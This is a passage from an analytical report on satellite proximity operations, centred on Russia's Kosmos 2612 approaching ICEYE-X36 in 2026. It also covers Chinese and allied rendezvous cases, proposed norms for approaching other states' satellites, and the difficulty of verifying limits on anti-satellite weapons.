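| 16 October | About 5 km | LeoLabs |
| 17 October | 1.02 km | Vantor's estimate with its image |

LeoLabs put the closest distance at about half a kilometre. Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026) dates the closest approach to 18 October.

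The sprint between 15 and 16 October took little fuel. At 15 orbits a day, a satellite closes 315 km in a day if its orbit is only about 2 km lower than its target's. Dropping that far and climbing back requires a change in speed of roughly 1 m/s each way, compared with more than 130 m/s to change the orbital plane by one degree. Getting into the target's plane took much more fuel, so the best early warning came in May and September, when the satellites were still far apart.

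The launch analyst Georgy Trishkin gave a much smaller distance, 26 metres, on his Telegram channel, and Meduza's *Russian military satellite comes dangerously close to a radar satellite* (2026) brought it to a wider audience. The figure matches a pass that Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36* computed for 19 October. But public orbital data are accurate only to within one to a few kilometres, which is far too coarse to support a figure of 26 metres, and America 2.0 does not use them to resolve gaps below about 2 km. Langbroek's forecast of "a few meters" had the same weakness, as he acknowledged.

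On 18 October Kosmos 2612 fired its engine again. Langbroek told readers that it could be leaving or preparing another approach, according to David (2026), in *Russia’s “Cat-and-Mouse” Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite*. LeoLabs saw it begin to drift away that day, and by 27 October Space Scout reported that it had moved off. ICEYE reported no damage and said it was tracking the situation and had designed its constellation for "continuity and resilience". SatNOGS's volunteer-run database, in its entry *ICEYE-X36*, gives orbital data from 3 December that put ICEYE-X36 at about 540 km, roughly its altitude in October. The database also lists the satellite as operational, but that does not prove its radar works.

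Almost all the public evidence came from companies and hobbyists. The Pentagon declined to give Novelly any details. The Ukrainian official said his country's military had heard about the manoeuvres in spring and summer but not about the latest ones. Even the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta relied on independent trackers for the dates of the burns in its article *Российский военный спутник "Космос-2612" догнал аппарат ICEYE-X36, который шпионит для Украины* (2026).

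### Inspection, intimidation or rehearsal

By mid-October, the burns were very unlikely to be a coincidence, because together they had matched the altitude, period and shape of another satellite's orbit, as a pursuit requires. LeoLabs called the movement a deliberate approach but said the intent behind it remained uncertain.

Knutov called Kosmos 2612 an inspector satellite, but the same interview presents its approach to ICEYE-X36 as proof that Russia will stop the West from using commercial satellites for reconnaissance, which sounds more like a threat. Photography alone would not explain matching ICEYE-X36's orbit, since Vantor took a photograph without doing so. Listening to ICEYE-X36's radio signals for hours would be a better reason.

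Others saw intimidation. Space Scout thought Russia might want to scare companies that were considering helping Ukraine. An expert quoted in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) thought the aim was "demonstrating military prowess in a manner that the Ukrainians cannot respond to".

The most alarming explanation was that Russia was preparing for an attack. Writing for the Washington think tank CSIS before the closest approach, Li (2026) warned in *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon* that Russia might be betting on a weak Western response to an attack. The Robert Lansing Institute's *Russia Tests the Limits of Space Deterrence* (2026) suggested that, if the manoeuvre data held up, Moscow was moving from observing Western satellites to practising how to disable them. Russia's record makes this explanation hard to dismiss. In 2020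 one of its satellites released an object at up to 186 metres per second, which US Space Command called a weapon test. In 2022 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliatory strike". But according to America 2.0, CSIS found no public evidence that Russia had ever released such an object near another country's satellite.

Trishkin thought Russia was trying to make ICEYE-X36 keep dodging until it had too little fuel to hold its orbit. This seems unlikely. Moving a couple of kilometres out of the way takes a velocity change of about 1 m/s, so using up the fuel would take a long campaign, and Kosmos 2612 left within days. Kosmos 2612 had also already made a far larger velocity change to reach the orbital plane than its target would need for a few dodges.

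The flight was most likely meant to intimidate, with some value as practice, though this is a guess. Disabling one of ICEYE's more than 70 satellites would not have cut Ukraine off from the company's images, but flying beside one where anyone could watch might worry every company in the business. A single flight can also gather intelligence while it frightens a company and trains a crew, and the planners may have wanted all three.

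America 2.0 handled the uncertainty well by saying in advance what would count as evidence. It calculated that Kosmos 2612 would drift about 15 km or more behind its target by 24 October if it made no further manoeuvres. If the satellite was still within a few kilometres on that date, it must have manoeuvred to stay there, which would establish deliberate shadowing. Kosmos 2612 went away instead. The test could distinguish a lasting escort from a single pass, but not reveal why Russia had made the pass.

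### Was it unlawful, or the first of its kind?

Space Scout said the approach was probably "a serious violation of international law", which goes too far. Aaron Brynildson, a space law professor, told Novelly that the law sets no strict limit on distance, although states generally keep at least six miles (about 10 km) apart. Knutov's view that the approach itself was lawful agrees with Raju's reading of the law. The best case against Russia would rest on the duty to consult in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. Russia could reply that it expected no harmful interference, or that gathering images for an army at war is not one of the peaceful activities the article protects.

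Space Scout also argues that ICEYE and its satellites are neutral, so Russia could not lawfully attack them. That is doubtful, because under the law of war, whether an object may be attacked depends on what it contributes to military action as well as on who owns it. Even if the argument were right, it would apply only to attacks, and approaching a satellite is not attacking it.

This was not the first close rendezvous with an unwilling target. In 2015 the Russian satellite Luch spent months between two Intelsat communications satellites in geostationary orbit. In 2019 a Russian satellite in a lower orbit released a smaller craft that stalked an American satellite, according to Albon (2025), in *China demonstrated ‘satellite dogfighting,’ Space Force general says*. But an astronomer cited in Tom's Hardware's *Russian military satellite closes from 200 miles to 3 miles* thought this could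 be the first unapproved rendezvous in low Earth orbit. That depends on counting only craft that match orbits and come very close. It would exclude cases such as the one in Behind the Black's *Two Russian satellites are maneuvering toward an American military satellite*, where the expected distances were 30 and 50 miles.

### China's refuelling flights and "dogfighting"

China's best-known recent manoeuvres also caused suspicion, although they involved only its own satellites. In January 2025 it launched Shijian-25, which the state news agency described as a test satellite for refuelling in orbit. Its partner, Shijian-21, had towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of the way in 2022. The two manoeuvred close to each other in geostationary orbit in June and had separated by the end of November, after what were probably the first refuelling tests in that orbit.

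China had announced a purpose for the mission, and what observers could see was consistent with it. China needed no foreign operator's consent. But it released nothing more about the mission, and Raju thinks this silence is why American experts began to speculate about its aims. Reporting the results under Article XI would have meant giving up some secrecy, but it would have settled the simplest questions, such as whether any fuel had moved. Even a true report could not have ruled out a threat, though, because a craft that can dock with a partner and tow a dead satellite might also be able to drag away a foreign one.

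The argument over a 2024 exercise was about what to call it. General Michael Guetlein, then the Space Force's second-in-command, said in March 2025 that commercial trackers had seen five objects moving "in and out and around each other in synchronicity and in control". He called this "dogfighting in space", after close combat between fighter aircraft. A spokesperson told Albon that the objects were three Shiyan-24C experimental satellites and two Shijian-6 craft, a type believed to gather signals intelligence.

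Raju objects that China was flying its own spacecraft, that no warring parties were involved, and that nothing showed preparation for combat. Her last point is the strongest, and the other two prove less because fighter pilots also train against their own side. Guetlein's description of the movements was an observation, but "dogfighting" was a conclusion about their purpose. He could fairly say that the skills would be useful in a fight, but satellites need the same coordination to inspect one another or fly in formation. People who heard only the word "dogfighting" could easily have thought that the trackers had seen a combat drill.

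A similar puzzle came up in June 2026, when China's secretive spaceplane released a small satellite that looped around another Chinese satellite and headed back. Asked about the spaceplane, China's foreign ministry said it had no information. The Straits Times' *US, China arm for space warfare* (2026), a Reuters investigation, adds that the United States also flies a secretive spaceplane.

### Announced approaches between allies

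In September 2025 an American satellite approached a British military communications satellite, reportedly to check how it was working. The two governments had agreed on the manoeuvre and announced it afterwards. In December the United States and France carried out a joint approach with two of their satellites and also reported success. Compared with the other cases, both approaches were good behaviour, because each operator had consented and the public heard about them.

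A Chinese satellite, Shiyan 12-01, passed about 83 km below during the manoeuvre, according to tracking data that Slingshot Aerospace gave to Reuters. The British announcement did not mention this. Specialists consider that distance fairly close at that altitude. Three experts with military backgrounds thought the operation was a signal to Beijing, and a retired British air force officer said it was "almost certainly" one. Neither government would discuss how close the Chinese satellite had been. Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, who took part in the operation, had said soon afterwards that such flights could be used to check on an ally's satellite or find out whether an adversary was "doing something it shouldn't".

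The experts may be right, though Shiyan 12-01 could also have been there by chance, or because China wanted to watch. Either way, the announcement was true but incomplete. The two allies had agreed to the exercise, but China couldn't tell from their agreement whether it was aimed at China. If the exercise was a signal, it worked rather like Kosmos 2612's approach, by showing a rival what the sender could do and letting trackers spread the news. But the Americans approached a satellite whose owner had consented.

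### When software or a fault may be responsible

These interpretations assume that somebody chose each movement, which is sometimes wrong. The DART collision of 2005 began with bad navigation data, but an outsider with perfect tracking and no knowledge of the mission would have seen one satellite chase another and ram it.

Software errors are a poor explanation for Kosmos 2612's whole approach. Its burns formed a consistent sequence over more than two weeks, and controllers had days between most of them in which to intervene. Intent is much harder to read at close range. If a craft hovering 500 metres from its target fires its thrusters and starts to close at 1 m/s, it will arrive in about eight minutes. The burn could be an attack, a routine correction, a response to a bad sensor reading or an attempt to avoid debris that the target's operator has not seen. In low orbit, both satellites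 may be out of contact with their controllers for the whole time.

The target's software can add to the risk of collision. Brynildson warned that a collision becomes much more likely if the pursuer and target both move at once. Two automatic avoidance systems could cause this, with each satellite dodging a path that the other had just left. If the operators shared a flight plan in advance, they could agree which satellite would hold its course.

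Automation also gives a hostile operator a ready excuse. "It was a malfunction" is as easy to say as "we mean no harm", and harder to disprove. The claim is more believable if the operator had published the intended path, reported the fault before anyone complained, and backed away as soon as it regained control. The targeted side also has difficulty proving who caused a failure. Langbroek wrote on 17 October that if ICEYE-X36 stopped working that night, it would look very suspicious but would still be hard to attribute to Kosmos 2612.

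If people approve a plan and software carries it out, their intent is easiest to find in the limits they set. A worried operator of a nearby satellite would want to know how close the craft may come, whether it retreats or carries on when it loses contact, and whether its controllers can stop it. The craft's operator could disclose these limits without revealing how its sensors work, and trackers could check at least the distance limits against what the craft did. A telephone call would help only if the controllers can stop the craft, so it would not have helped with DART, which could not receive commands.

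## Rules for approaching another state's satellite

A published flight plan or an emergency telephone number helps only if operators choose to provide one. Several organisations want states to promise such measures in advance. Their proposals rest on a few overlapping ideas that are easily confused.

Consent is permission given before the approach by whoever is responsible for the target. Coordination is the practical work two operators do together, such as agreeing which satellite will hold its course if something goes wrong. Notice is an operator's announcement of a manoeuvre, made without waiting for an answer. A distance rule sets a boundary around the target, often called a keep-out zone. A rule could instead be based on delta-v, meaning how large a burn the visitor still needs to reach the target.

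An operator could give full notice of an approach that the target's owner had refused, or get permission and then fail to coordinate. It may also be unclear who can give permission. For ICEYE-X36, both the Finnish-founded company and the United States, which registered the satellite, could have claimed the right to refuse an approach by Kosmos 2612.

### Why distance is a poor measure

Keep-out zones already work around the International Space Station, whose developers wrote strict requirements for visiting spacecraft. Reesman and Rogers, in *In Your Space*, suggest that the United States use the station's rules as a model for satellites generally, by setting criteria for keep-out zones and deciding how far ground controllers should be able to intervene. But the station was built to receive visitors, and its rules cover only one orbit. The same keep-out distance would protect satellites much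 better in some orbits than in others.

A small burn along the direction of flight shifts a satellite in the same way that a push shifts an asteroid. After one orbit, the satellite is ahead of or behind its old schedule by about

shift per orbit = 3 × T × Δv

where T is the orbital period. In geostationary orbit T is 86,164 seconds, so closing a 50 km gap in one orbit takes 50,000 / (3 × 86,164), or about 0.19 m/s. At an altitude of 500 km the period is about 5,680 seconds, and closing the same gap takes about 2.9 m/s. A craft that wants to stop beside its target needs a second burn of the same size.

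These figures make a geostationary target look 15 times easier to reach, but the slower craft takes a day to get there and the faster one about an hour and a half. Given the same time, the costs look quite different:

| Time to close 50 km | Delta-v at 500 km | Delta-v in geostationary orbit |
|---|---|---|
| About 95 minutes | 2.9 m/s | 9 m/s |
| One day | 0.19 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| One week | 0.03 m/s | 0.03 m/s |

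A 50 km zone could therefore give its owner between 95 minutes and a week of warning, depending on how much propellant the approaching satellite burns. Even the fastest approach in the table takes little propellant for a servicing craft.

Harmless traffic can also look threatening when judged by distance alone. Suppose two satellites at 500 km have orbital planes 10 degrees apart. They might pass within 50 km of each other, but at 1.3 km per second they would stay that close for little more than a minute. To stay beside the other, one would have to change its velocity by about 1,300 m/s, far more than most satellites can. If 10,000 satellites shared a band 100 km deep at that altitude, each would have hundreds of these encounters a day, so a rule that treated them all as intrusions would be useless.

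Samson argues that the delta-v needed for an approach is often a better guide to the threat than distance. That is right for a craft sent to stay and inspect or grab something, but wrong for one sent to ram. In the example above, the visiting craft could shift its arrival at the crossing point by 10 km with a burn of only 0.6 m/s one orbit earlier. A delta-v rule would have to specify which kind of approach it covered.

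It would also need information that military operators keep secret, such as how much propellant a craft has left. Grossi's *Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations via Reachability Analysis* describes a method that computes every state a craft could reach with the control available to it. Outsiders could run a similar calculation on a foreign satellite, but they would have to guess some of the inputs.

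A more practical rule could apply when one craft begins to match another's orbit. The Aerospace Corporation (2018) defines rendezvous as matching the plane, altitude and phasing of two or more satellites. Trackers can see when a craft is matching another's plane and altitude. If states had to explain an approach once their craft had roughly matched both, Russia would have owed an explanation by about 12 October, four days before Kosmos 2612 arrived. A 50 km zone would have given about four hours' warning at the speed Kosmos 2612 closed the gap. Satellites with no hostile purpose would sometimes trigger the same rule in popular orbits, so it would be reasonable only as a duty to explain, not as a ban.

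### What servicing companies have agreed

The most detailed rules for close approaches come from industry. In 2017 DARPA created the Consortium for Execution of Rendezvous and Servicing Operations, or CONFERS, which has since become an independent trade association. By the end of 2022 it had more than 60 members from eleven countries. Under the four principles it published in 2018, operations should be consensual, lawful, responsible and transparent (CONFERS, 2020).

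Under the first principle, a company services a satellite only by agreement with the parties involved. New Space Economy's *What Is CONFERS and Why Is It Important* (2026) explains that an owner needs confidence that no other company will approach, photograph or move its satellite without permission. The transparency principle covers parties outside that agreement. In comments to the US Commerce Department, CONFERS (2023) said that operators should tell the relevant states about the "general nature, conduct, locations, and results" of servicing, wording that closely follows Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty. Operators should also coordinate with anyone the work could reasonably affect.

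These ideas became a formal standard, ISO 24330, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in July 2022. According to ISO's *Space systems* (2022), an initial group of 26 companies spent 18 months on the first drafts, at six workshops in the United States and Germany. Secure World Foundation's *Satellite Servicing Standards and Policy* (2022) calls ISO 24330 the first international standard for satellite servicing. Its 19 pages cover topics such as contracting with the client, choosing a trajectory, warning third parties and sharing information about faults. It leaves the technical detail to later standards.

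Getting consent is little extra work for a servicing company, because its customer has to hire it anyway. The standard is voluntary, but a regulator can make it a condition of a licence, and an insurer can ask whether a mission follows it. In its 2023 comments, CONFERS proposed another incentive, making some transparency a minimum requirement for taking part in the American government's new traffic-coordination service. That would put pressure on secretive operators, although withholding collision warnings from a satellite would also endanger others nearby.

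Military inspection craft have no client and probably no insurer, so these incentives do little to restrain them. States themselves have to agree on rules for these craft.

### Proposals for states

The UN's Long-term Sustainability Guidelines are the most widely accepted starting point. The UN's space committee adopted these 21 voluntary guidelines in 2019. States that follow them share contact details, register their satellites more fully, and check for predicted close approaches before launch and in flight. The guidelines cover close approaches mainly as accidents to foresee and avoid, and none is specifically about approaching another satellite on purpose.

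In 2021 Lloyd Austin, then US secretary of defence, told his forces to follow five "tenets of responsible behavior" in space, and US Space Command issued a more detailed version in 2023. The tenets call on forces to show due regard for others, limit long-lasting debris, avoid harmful interference, keep a safe separation and communicate well. They don't require permission to approach, so an American satellite could inspect a Chinese one unasked and still comply. They bind only American forces, and a later secretary can withdraw them.

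It is unclear whether the Pentagon still applies them, but they still circulate among diplomats. Reitmann (2026), in *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats*, repeatedly cited the 2023 version when he offered draft rules to a UN working group in July.

The Secure World Foundation would go much further. In July 2026 it suggested that states commit to refrain from "non-consensual and uncoordinated" approaches. Its *Statement to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), from about two weeks earlier, used the phrase "non-cooperative and uncoordinated". "Non-consensual" is the better word, because engineers call a target non-cooperative when it gives the visitor no help, and a dead satellite gives none even if its owner has agreed to the approach. The "and" could also cause trouble, because a state that sent the target's operator a flight plan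 and went ahead after a refusal might say that it had tried to coordinate.

The June statement also gives three tests for a good confidence-building measure: it should have been shown to work in practice, other parties should be able to verify it, and it should reduce mistrust. A promise to refrain from uncoordinated approaches can be verified, since trackers can see the approach and the target's operator can say whether it agreed. But there is little evidence that the promise works in practice. China, Russia and the United States all make such approaches regularly, according to Samson, and their restraint would matter most.

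The foundation replies that any state can adopt the promise alone, and that it would become a norm as others followed. A country with no inspection craft could adopt it without changing anything it does, but Germany would have to give something up, because it wants bodyguard satellites that can inspect an adversary's systems.

### The drafts of July 2026

Reitmann works at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a think tank. He based his draft on *The Space Norms Atlas* (2026), his catalogue of about 150 norms that states had proposed over 13 years of UN meetings. The draft has different requirements for different kinds of approach:

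- Before docking or capture, the visitor must have "agreed and coordinated with the target object owner, operator, or other responsible party".
- Before an approach that is part of a defence test or exercise, the state must publish at least the timing, the trajectories and its precautions against harmful interference.
- For every approach, the craft must have an effective collision-avoidance system and follow a path that does not endanger others. The operation must also comply with the Outer Space Treaty and the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force.

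A military craft could therefore fly to within 500 metres of a foreign satellite, stay for a week and leave, without permission or notice, as long as it touched nothing and its government did not call the flight a test or exercise. Russia could say this describes Kosmos 2612. This gap may make the draft easier for the major space powers to accept, but it means the draft does not cover many of the flights that cause the most suspicion.

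Some of its less prominent provisions are better. States would announce in advance when a satellite was going to release a smaller one, and would make sure the release endangered no others. They would keep their lasers from harmfully interfering with other satellites' sensors. Operators, including military ones, would publish contact details and answer messages from other operators in good time. A government could accept that last duty without revealing anything about its satellites, and it would help whenever two craft were drifting toward each other and nobody knew whether anyone was controlling them.

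Pakistan presented its own draft at the same session. According to VCDNP (2026), the draft offers text for both a possible treaty and voluntary norms, and covers uncoordinated approaches, the use of force and deliberate damage. It currently consists of high-level principles, so it is not yet possible to tell how it would apply to a particular approach. Pakistan plans to add technical detail with help from other delegations before the group's recommendations are due in mid-2028.

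CISS, a think tank in Islamabad, is more specific, though it does not speak for Pakistan's government. It recommends advance notice, hotlines, and keep-out zones around high-value geostationary satellites. Zones suit that orbit better than low orbit because most nearby satellites drift slowly and few others cross at high speed. CISS also wants states to agree on terms for grading an approach, from "likely benign" through "warrants inquiry" to an imminent threat. The middle grade is the most useful because it lets a worried government act without assuming the worst. The scale would work only if rivals graded the same behaviour the same way, and they judge risk differently. Samson points out that an operator's tolerance depends on what its satellite does, how quickly the operator could replace it, and how well the operator can see what is happening around it.

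### The Incidents at Sea model

Samson suggests that states begin with talks like those that led to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two navies' warships and aircraft had shadowed and harassed each other for years. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan.

The agreement allowed the shadowing to continue but regulated how crews did it. A ship watching another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision and could not hinder or endanger it. Crews could not aim guns or missiles at a passing ship to simulate an attack, launch objects towards it or shine searchlights on its bridge. Ships had to signal their manoeuvres when close together, and each side gave three to five days' warning of activities that would endanger navigation. Naval officers also met every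 year to review incidents in private. The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances, but the final text contained none.

Much of this would suit orbit well. The navies needed only to recognise dangerous conduct, without having to define a weapon, disclose what a ship was for or trust each other's motives. Several of the banned acts have close equivalents in space. Releasing an object at high speed near another country's satellite resembles firing something towards a ship, and dazzling a satellite's camera resembles shining a searchlight on a ship's bridge. Reitmann's provisions on lasers and released objects deal with the same dangers. The lack of a fixed distance is also an advantage, because 50 km can mean very little in orbit.

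The model fits badly in other ways. A captain can slow down, turn or stop, and both crews know from the rules of navigation who must give way. A satellite cannot stop, its avoidance burns use propellant it may not be able to replace, and there is no agreed right of way in orbit. Captains can also see each other and signal by flag, lamp or radio, whereas satellites carry no crew and both may be out of contact with their controllers when they come close.

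Hostile moves are also harder to recognise in orbit than at sea. A gun turret swinging towards a ship is an obvious threat, but a satellite turning to photograph its neighbour looks much the same as one turning to dazzle its sensors. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covered two navies, whereas an agreement for orbit would include China, several other military powers and private companies such as ICEYE. Governments would have to apply the rules to their companies, as Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty authorises and requires them to do.

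A collision in orbit could also leave debris that threatens everyone's spacecraft for decades, so other states have a claim to be told about dangerous approaches. The agreement's private meetings would not keep them informed. But rivals are more candid in private, so a sensible arrangement might combine private talks about particular incidents with public notice of planned manoeuvres.

### Testing a consent rule

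A rule requiring consent for every approach would be simple and would work fairly well for debris. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a satellite's owner still owns it after it stops working, and the state that registered it keeps jurisdiction over it. Space has no equivalent of maritime salvage law, which lets a stranger rescue a ship in distress and claim a reward. A company that wants to pull down another state's rocket stage therefore already needs permission. The mission takes years to prepare, so asking first adds little delay.

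The owner of a dead rocket stage may refuse a request to approach it because it contains secret equipment, or may never answer, while the stage continues to threaten other satellites. Treating silence as permission would be dangerous, because a spy could deliberately send the request to the wrong address and then approach the object. States could instead publish lists of dead objects that any licensed operator may inspect or remove. Some states would leave their most dangerous debris off the list, and no consent rule can prevent that.

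Bodyguard satellites make these rules harder to apply. When an unfamiliar craft approaches a satellite that has a bodyguard, the craft and the bodyguard end up close together, and each operator can accuse the other of approaching without permission. The record of engine burns would usually show which one approached, for example if the bodyguard stayed beside its own satellite while the other craft manoeuvred towards them.

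But a bodyguard satellite may have to approach an intruder without coordination, which would break the rule it was enforcing. States could make an exception that allowed a bodyguard to follow and photograph an intruder after an uncoordinated approach, but not to touch it except in self-defence. They would have to define the protected satellite's neighbourhood narrowly. Otherwise an ambitious commander could use the exception to patrol much of the geostationary ring. An intruder's operator would also have good reason to fear that a bodyguard converted from a debris remover, like those Pultarova describes, could grab the intruder as well as photograph it.

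Whether the rule is binding matters because international law sometimes lets a state answer an unlawful act with a countermeasure that would otherwise be unlawful. Breaking a voluntary promise is not unlawful, so it gives the other state no such right. A state doesn't need that right to move its bodyguard satellite close to an intruder, since approaching is already lawful, but it would need it to push the intruder away.

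Suspected weapons are the hardest case for a rule that requires the owner's consent before an approach. A government may want a closer look at a foreign satellite that has released an object at high speed or flown near the government's missile-warning satellites. If the satellite is a weapon, its owner has the most reason to refuse. A strict consent rule would therefore protect the satellites that most need inspection, and a government that obeyed it would know less about a rival that ignored it.

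### Do inspectors need freedom to approach?

Military operators have reason to resist a general rule requiring consent for close approaches. The United States, which often inspects Chinese satellites at close range, would have to give up a source of intelligence in return for a promise from Russia and China that it might not believe. That intelligence can also be reassuring, since a state that can examine a suspicious satellite and find nothing alarming has less reason to prepare for an attack.

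An inspector can learn a lot about a satellite without staying close to it. From 50 km, a telescope with a 30 cm mirror can in principle make out details about 10 cm across, enough to show a robotic arm or a large antenna. A craft that takes pictures as it passes at that distance gives the owner much less to fear than one that stays. Moving to 1 km would make the picture fifty times sharper, but a picture of the outside wouldn't show what the software would do next. Staying close is most useful for listening to faint radio signals or watching how a satellite behaves over time, and a rule that limited long stays would make both harder.

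Advance notice would also make inspections less revealing, because an operator who knows that an inspector is coming can switch off a transmitter or turn an instrument away, though it cannot hide a robotic arm fixed to the outside. A few hours' notice would let the two operators agree who will hold course, while leaving little time for concealment. In low orbit, the inspecting operator might have to give notice before the final burn, since the last 50 km can take less than two hours.

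The objection is a good reason to reject a rule that requires consent for every approach. It does not justify touching another state's satellite without permission, because inspection doesn't require contact. It also gives little reason to refuse to give notice before a long stay close by. The 1972 agreement is a useful precedent because both navies kept the right to watch each other and gave up only the most dangerous ways of doing it. Under a similar agreement in orbit, the United States would lose some surprise but get warning of flights like Kosmos 2612's. It has so many satellites to protect that it would probably gain more than it lost.

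## Why it is hard to verify what a satellite is for

Anyone with a good radar can check whether a satellite kept to a published flight plan. Checking a ban on anti-satellite weapons (ASATs) would be much harder, because someone would first have to determine which satellites are weapons. UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes verification as monitoring what states do, analysing the data, and judging whether each state is keeping its obligations. The judgement is partly political, because governments consider more than the data.

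The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. People still disagree about whether the attempts failed because limits were hard to verify, or whether the two governments used that difficulty as an excuse. Better tracking might solve the problem if verification was the real obstacle, but it would achieve much less if verification was an excuse.

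### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the fact that nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart. States have still limited some of these weapons, so dual use alone cannot explain why they failed to limit others. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the outcome depends partly on two properties of the technology, which they call distinguishability and integration.

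Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The most obvious factor is appearance. A battleship has armour and heavy guns that a cargo ship lacks, while some biological agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic. Vaynman and Volpe also consider whether the military and civilian versions are made and deployed differently, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other, since a slow conversion gives other countries time to notice.

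When weapons are hard to distinguish from harmless satellites, states face a detection problem because they need much more information to catch a cheat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 satellites are secretly weapons, and an observer has a test that flags 95 per cent of the weapons but also 5 per cent of the harmless satellites. The test will flag nine or ten weapons and about 500 harmless satellites, so only about one in 50 flagged satellites will be a weapon. The observer can improve on this by spending more on intelligence or by asking to look inside the satellites.

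Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when a technology has many uses and costs little to adapt to new ones. Drones are highly integrated, whereas nuclear technology, though important, is used for only a few purposes, at isolated sites.

High integration causes a disclosure problem, because an inspector who looks at one thing also learns about others. Suppose a country lets foreign inspectors into a factory to show that it makes no armed drones. They might discover weaknesses in unarmed military drones that share the same parts, or see other equipment on the site. They could also estimate how many drones the country could build in a war, or steal a commercial design.

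Closer inspection makes the detection problem easier and the disclosure problem worse. The theory therefore predicts different prospects for agreement in four situations:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects (2 episodes) | Modest prospects, with restricted inspections or none (16 episodes) |
| Hard to distinguish | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections (6 episodes) | Worst prospects, a "dead zone" (5 episodes) |

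### Testing the theory on 24 technologies

The episodes in the table come from a list of every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or to carry one. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, supporting technologies such as communications, and manufacturing methods. Most of these would have fallen into the dead zone, and no international agreement limits them, so including them would have overstated the evidence for the theory. That left 24 technologies, which make 29 episodes because some changed character over time and count more than once.

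The researchers followed a written codebook for each episode. They scored distinguishability as high or low, and scored military and civilian integration separately. They then checked whether states had signed an agreement, what inspections it allowed, and what negotiators had said about detection and disclosure. For failed talks, they also examined governments' internal discussions.

Space technology before 1970 and long-range rockets after 1970 had the best prospects for agreement, and both produced agreements. Rockets are the more informative case because missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground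 silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

Better spy satellites may also explain that change. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the improvement to visible differences between the rockets. Both probably mattered, since analysts could recognize a distinctive silo only if they could photograph it.

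When technologies were hard to distinguish but had few uses, states sometimes accepted intrusive inspections, with nuclear power as the main example. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no concern about military secrets beyond it. In the 16 episodes where technologies were easy to distinguish but widely used, states often relied on their own intelligence, as they did for the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. In others of the 16, they restricted inspectors, as in the Korean armistice, which let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

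The dead zone contains cyber weapons and motor vehicles. Biotechnology has been in it since 1953, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to join them. The only agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system.

The pattern fits the theory, but the test is weaker than the number of episodes suggests, because only seven fall into the two extreme groups. One of those is motor vehicles, and the lack of a treaty limiting lorries proves little if nobody had much to gain from one. The paper also counts the Biological Weapons Convention as support, arguing that it is flawed because nobody can verify it properly. That is reasonable if the theory is about agreements that states can check, but it also means that a technology in the dead zone can have a treaty if governments are willing to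 sign one they cannot check.

### From easy to hard in about a decade

Early satellites met the conditions that the theory treats as favourable. They did a few specialised jobs, and military and civilian ones looked and flew differently. American analysts had little trouble working out what Soviet satellites were for. A 1966 report on Soviet "bombs in orbit" concluded that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program."

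The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit. It lets states visit one another's stations on the Moon, but it has no procedure for inspecting satellites. American officials thought their own intelligence could police the ban. The ban was only a narrow success, because both superpowers were working on anti-satellite weapons in the 1960s and the treaty did not restrict non-nuclear ones. Officials who could recognise a nuclear bomb in orbit might still not recognise a small satellite built to ram another.

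In the 1970s it became harder to tell what space technology was for. The Soviet Union launched its Salyut space stations and the United States launched Skylab, and both countries practised docking, a skill as useful for sabotage as for repair. A 1982 CIA assessment warned that the planned Mir station would give the Soviet military cover for research on anti-satellite weapons and on hunting submarines. Soviet officials feared that the American Space Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow.

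Satellites also spread through armed forces and the economy. The American military used them for precision strikes and surveillance, and the Soviet military increasingly depended on them for navigation and intelligence. By the 1980s, commercial satellites served shipping and land surveying. Letting foreign inspectors examine a satellite could now reveal much more than whether it carried a weapon.

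Vaynman and Volpe define distinguishability by whether an observer can tell military from civilian use. This understates the detection problem in orbit, because an ASAT ban depends on telling weapons from everything else, including harmless military satellites. Everyone knew that Kosmos 2612 was military, for example, but not whether it was a weapon.

### The failed talks and the Space Shuttle

In May 1978 President Carter made it official policy to "seek a verifiable ban on anti-satellite capabilities". His officials had acknowledged in August 1977 that verification would be extremely difficult, because so many spacecraft built for other purposes could also serve as weapons.

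By June 1978, Soviet negotiators were making "frequent" requests to put the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, although it would not fly until 1981. In a 2024 study for the Aerospace Corporation, Gleason explains that they objected to its robotic arm, its ability to manoeuvre, and a cargo bay that could bring objects back to Earth. The Americans answered that the Shuttle would "not be used as an ASAT system in any respect", but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this.

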